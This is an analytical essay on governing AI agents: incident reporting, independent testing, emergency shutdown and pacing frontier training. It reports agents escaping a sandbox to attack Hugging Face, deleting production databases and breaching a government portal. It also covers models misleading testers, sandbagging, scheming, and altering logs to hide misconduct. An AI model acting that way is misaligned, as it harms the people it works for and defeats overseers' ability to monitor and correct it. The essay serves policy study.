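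The pauses and the shelved release show that a leading developer will accept delays and lost revenue after a serious incident. They don't show that it would accept a delay of many months or stop before an incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Outsiders have had some chance to check its work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

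## Which measures serve both concerns and where they compete

The outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's internal systems could have spent that time testing agents that businesses already use. Critics have long made the broader complaint that worry about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

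### Does one danger distract people from the other?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

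Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

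| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

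P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

Only one result in the table supports the complaint. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not appear in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. Its unadjusted figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, at least among Americans. People in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

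### Why public concern is a weak guide to resources

The experiments let participants rate both dangers highly, so they don't show how a regulator would divide a limited number of inspectors between them. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show how years of campaigning affect a legislature's timetable or a research funder's priorities. Relatively few people make those decisions, and they may respond to lobbying, recent disasters or their own interests more than to public opinion.

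A jurisdiction with more laws and guidance on AI does not necessarily have more on any particular measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 45 relevant provisions in Australia and 44 in the UK, but only two in each country concerned reporting serious incidents. Israel had eight relevant provisions, three of which concerned such reporting.

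The strongest argument that the two concerns compete is about money and staff. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that policymakers and researchers with increasingly limited resources should spend most of their effort on urgent harms. It relied partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which looks weaker now. But it also suggested that work on the misalignment of current models might help with later models, and a grant for such work would serve both concerns.

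Concern about one danger can also lead to concern about the other. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents a "warning shot" and asked developers to coordinate the pace of their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Campaigners also have a reason to start with present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raised concern about AI, whereas warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Several of these researchers work for campaign or policy groups, so they have a professional interest in the answer.

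None of this shows how officials divide their time between the two concerns. To find out, someone would have to compare staff hours, grants and legislative time before and after interest in one of them surged.

### Seven measures compared

Whether two concerns compete also depends on the measure. A rule that helps with both costs a regulator only one set of inspectors.

| Measure | Today's agents | Much more capable agents | Main assumption |
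|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Helps a lot | Helps for a time | The agent can't get around the limits |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps if weaker systems fail first | Somebody notices the incident |
| Independent testing | Helps | Uncertain | The agent behaves in use as it did in the test |
| Emergency shutdown | Helps | Helps if people act in time | People know what is running and where |
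| Liability and insurance | Helps | Helps only before a catastrophe | The responsible party can pay, or must insure |
| Consumer confirmation rules | Helps with purchases | Hardly helps | People read what they approve |
| Limits on training | Hardly helps | Could help most | Governments can check compliance, and people use the extra time |

Limited permissions come closest to serving both concerns, because they work whatever the agent's aims are. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends dividing access to critical systems instead of concentrating it in one agent. That would have protected PocketOS's backups, and it would also reduce what a hostile agent could reach. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started in a sandbox, so limits protect only as long as the agent can't find a flaw in them. Commercial pressure also works against limiting access.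 Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents: Cascading Risks, Coordinated Action*, reports that some researchers at leading developers think agents work best with wide access. But an agent that can see the whole screen can read encrypted messages after the app has decrypted them.

Independent testing reveals ordinary faults, such as an agent that emails customer records to strangers. It is less reliable when the agent recognises that it is being tested. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable method for minimising this. Tests can still show what a model can do, provided it doesn't underperform on purpose.

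*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that responders may need information within hours or even minutes for an emergency shutdown, while the EU allows 2 to 15 days for reports of serious incidents. A human controller may also be too slow. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllable AI, doesn't assume that the controller is human, because people can't observe or interpret many critical changes inside an AI system in real time. Some systems also have no central switch. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the models run locally, no developer could stop such a worm by closing an account.

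Liability deters through the fear of paying damages, so it has little force when the harm would be too great for any court to repair. Compulsory insurance could still help beforehand, because an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous project. Insurers would need data on losses, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports. Developers and deployers disagree about who should pay. Mohanty found that developers want responsibility to fall closest to where the agent acts, while deployers reply that developers design the guardrails.

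Confirmation rules like the EU's proposed Article 26 apply to contracts. They could prevent an unwanted purchase, but they wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer, because that involves no contract to confirm.

### A reporting duty in two cases

If a reporting duty had existed in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Replit would have told a regulator that an agent doing development work could reach live customer data. The regulator could have warned other companies that give agents access to databases, and cloud providers might have added a confirmation step before large deletions. That step might have prevented PocketOS from losing its data nine months after the Replit deletion.

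The Replit deletion was already public, but that didn't protect PocketOS. A report helps only if somebody acts on it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* therefore recommends that developers make plans to fix failures, that authorities check whether they have done so, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. It also recommends reporting near misses and independently investigating serious cases.

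A useful incident report would have to explain causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides them into three kinds. System factors come from the agent's design and training. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, such as the unlimited token at PocketOS. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does, such as assuming that a token was meant for its task. The division matters because different people can correct each kind. PocketOS could have replaced the token, for example, but only a developer could have changed the model.

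Investigators would need the agent's logs, documentation about the system and information about its tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, adds to this list records of what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. An attacker might plant an instruction there months before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to trace such an attack. Detailed reports could also leak private data, and attackers might target the reporting system itself.

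#### When the agent hides what it does

Suppose a much more capable agent copies confidential files and alters the logs. The company would see nothing wrong, so it would have nothing to report and would still be obeying the law.

The duty might still help if the agent were good at hiding its attempts but not perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it conceals 95% of them. Over ten attempts, there is about a 40% chance that somebody notices at least one. If it conceals 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that whether one attempt is noticed doesn't affect the chance of noticing the others. An agent that had found one dependable way to alter logs might hide all ten, and a single attempt would be enough if the damage were permanent.

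Fewer reports could mean that agents have become better at hiding misbehaviour, rather than safer. In research that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) objects that the organisation running an agent controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure, even when the agent doesn't deceive anyone. For example, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), it waited about a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. *Deviant Machines* also recommends counting the cases that developers contained, because failures alone don't show how often safeguards work.

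Some evidence comes from outside the companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched 183,420 AI transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned aims) or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject can't easily explain the whole rise, though growing use of agents might.

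Eastern Eye (2026) reports that their project had logged more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026, although most cases came from software developers using AI at work. The label covers much more than permanent loss of control. The project can log an incident only if a user notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it, so this method too is least likely to catch the best-hidden behaviour.

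### Who should have to report

Current reporting duties fall mainly on developers of the most advanced models, and are narrow even for them. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that both states use essentially the same definition as California and that no breakout has clearly met it.

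OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all, because the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property.

Governments have since begun to ask for more disclosure. After Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Australia has agreed to consider mandatory reporting within set deadlines (UA.News, *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*).

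Rules aimed at a few developers are comparatively cheap to enforce, and they reach the companies that train the most capable models. But they don't cover a car rental software company with a badly configured agent, or the owner of an OpenClaw installation. Matias and Zhang criticize New York's law for this gap. The law covers models based on the cost and computing power of their training.

Extending the duty to everyone who deploys an agent would uncover more of these cases, but it would also create more work for businesses and the regulator. If 100,000 businesses each reported one near miss a month, the regulator would receive 1.2 million reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 300,000 hours, or more than 170 full-time staff. A florist would have to report an agent's double-booked delivery, and the regulator would learn nothing from that report about how developers train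 frontier models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) acknowledges this burden but also presents the counterargument that full reporting can reveal harms that look insignificant one at a time.

Matias and Zhang suggest judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. A reporting duty might cover an agent that can move money or change medical records but exempt one that only arranges meetings. CSET has proposed combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, which could cover some of the cases left out. This would reduce the conflict, but a legislature would still have to decide whether to send its next ten inspectors to AI laboratories or hospitals.

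### Pacing the Frontier

Proposals to limit training differ greatly in how much they would restrict. *Coordinated Pausing* ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities and cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The call had over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

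"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asked for less. It called on the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including both technology and rules. The Decoder points out that the letter calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives.

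The signatories want governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement could change that only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

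OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. The signatories disagree about what should follow. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

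The letter's wording covers both concerns. Nate Soares complains that "emerging risks" could mean either agents that break out of test environments or future AI that replaces humanity. He finds the letter too soft because he doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because it let more people sign.

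Slower training would not have removed the unlimited token at PocketOS, but it might help with today's agents indirectly, by giving businesses more time to repair their systems before the next model arrives. Axios reports that Altman made a similar point after the attack on Hugging Face, saying that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

### Would restrictions slow useful defences?

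Improve the News summarises opponents' reply that pausing research makes things more dangerous because defenders need hands-on experience. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's filter caught most of the dangerous commands that human testers approved, and OpenAI used its strongest models to find flaws in its own sandboxes.

The objection that limits would hurt defenders is stronger against limits on access to existing models than against limits on training new ones. If a company postpones training its next model, a hospital can still use the current one to look for weaknesses in its network. If a government restricts access to existing models, the hospital loses that help, but an attacker with a stolen or openly available model can keep using it.

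Even a limit on training could hurt defenders if attackers obtained a better model from a developer that ignored the limit, because defenders would have only older tools to counter it. But current tools may be good enough to make extra time valuable. Mowshowitz quotes one supporter of a slowdown who used to think a delay was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much agents sped up the work of the best safety researchers he knew.
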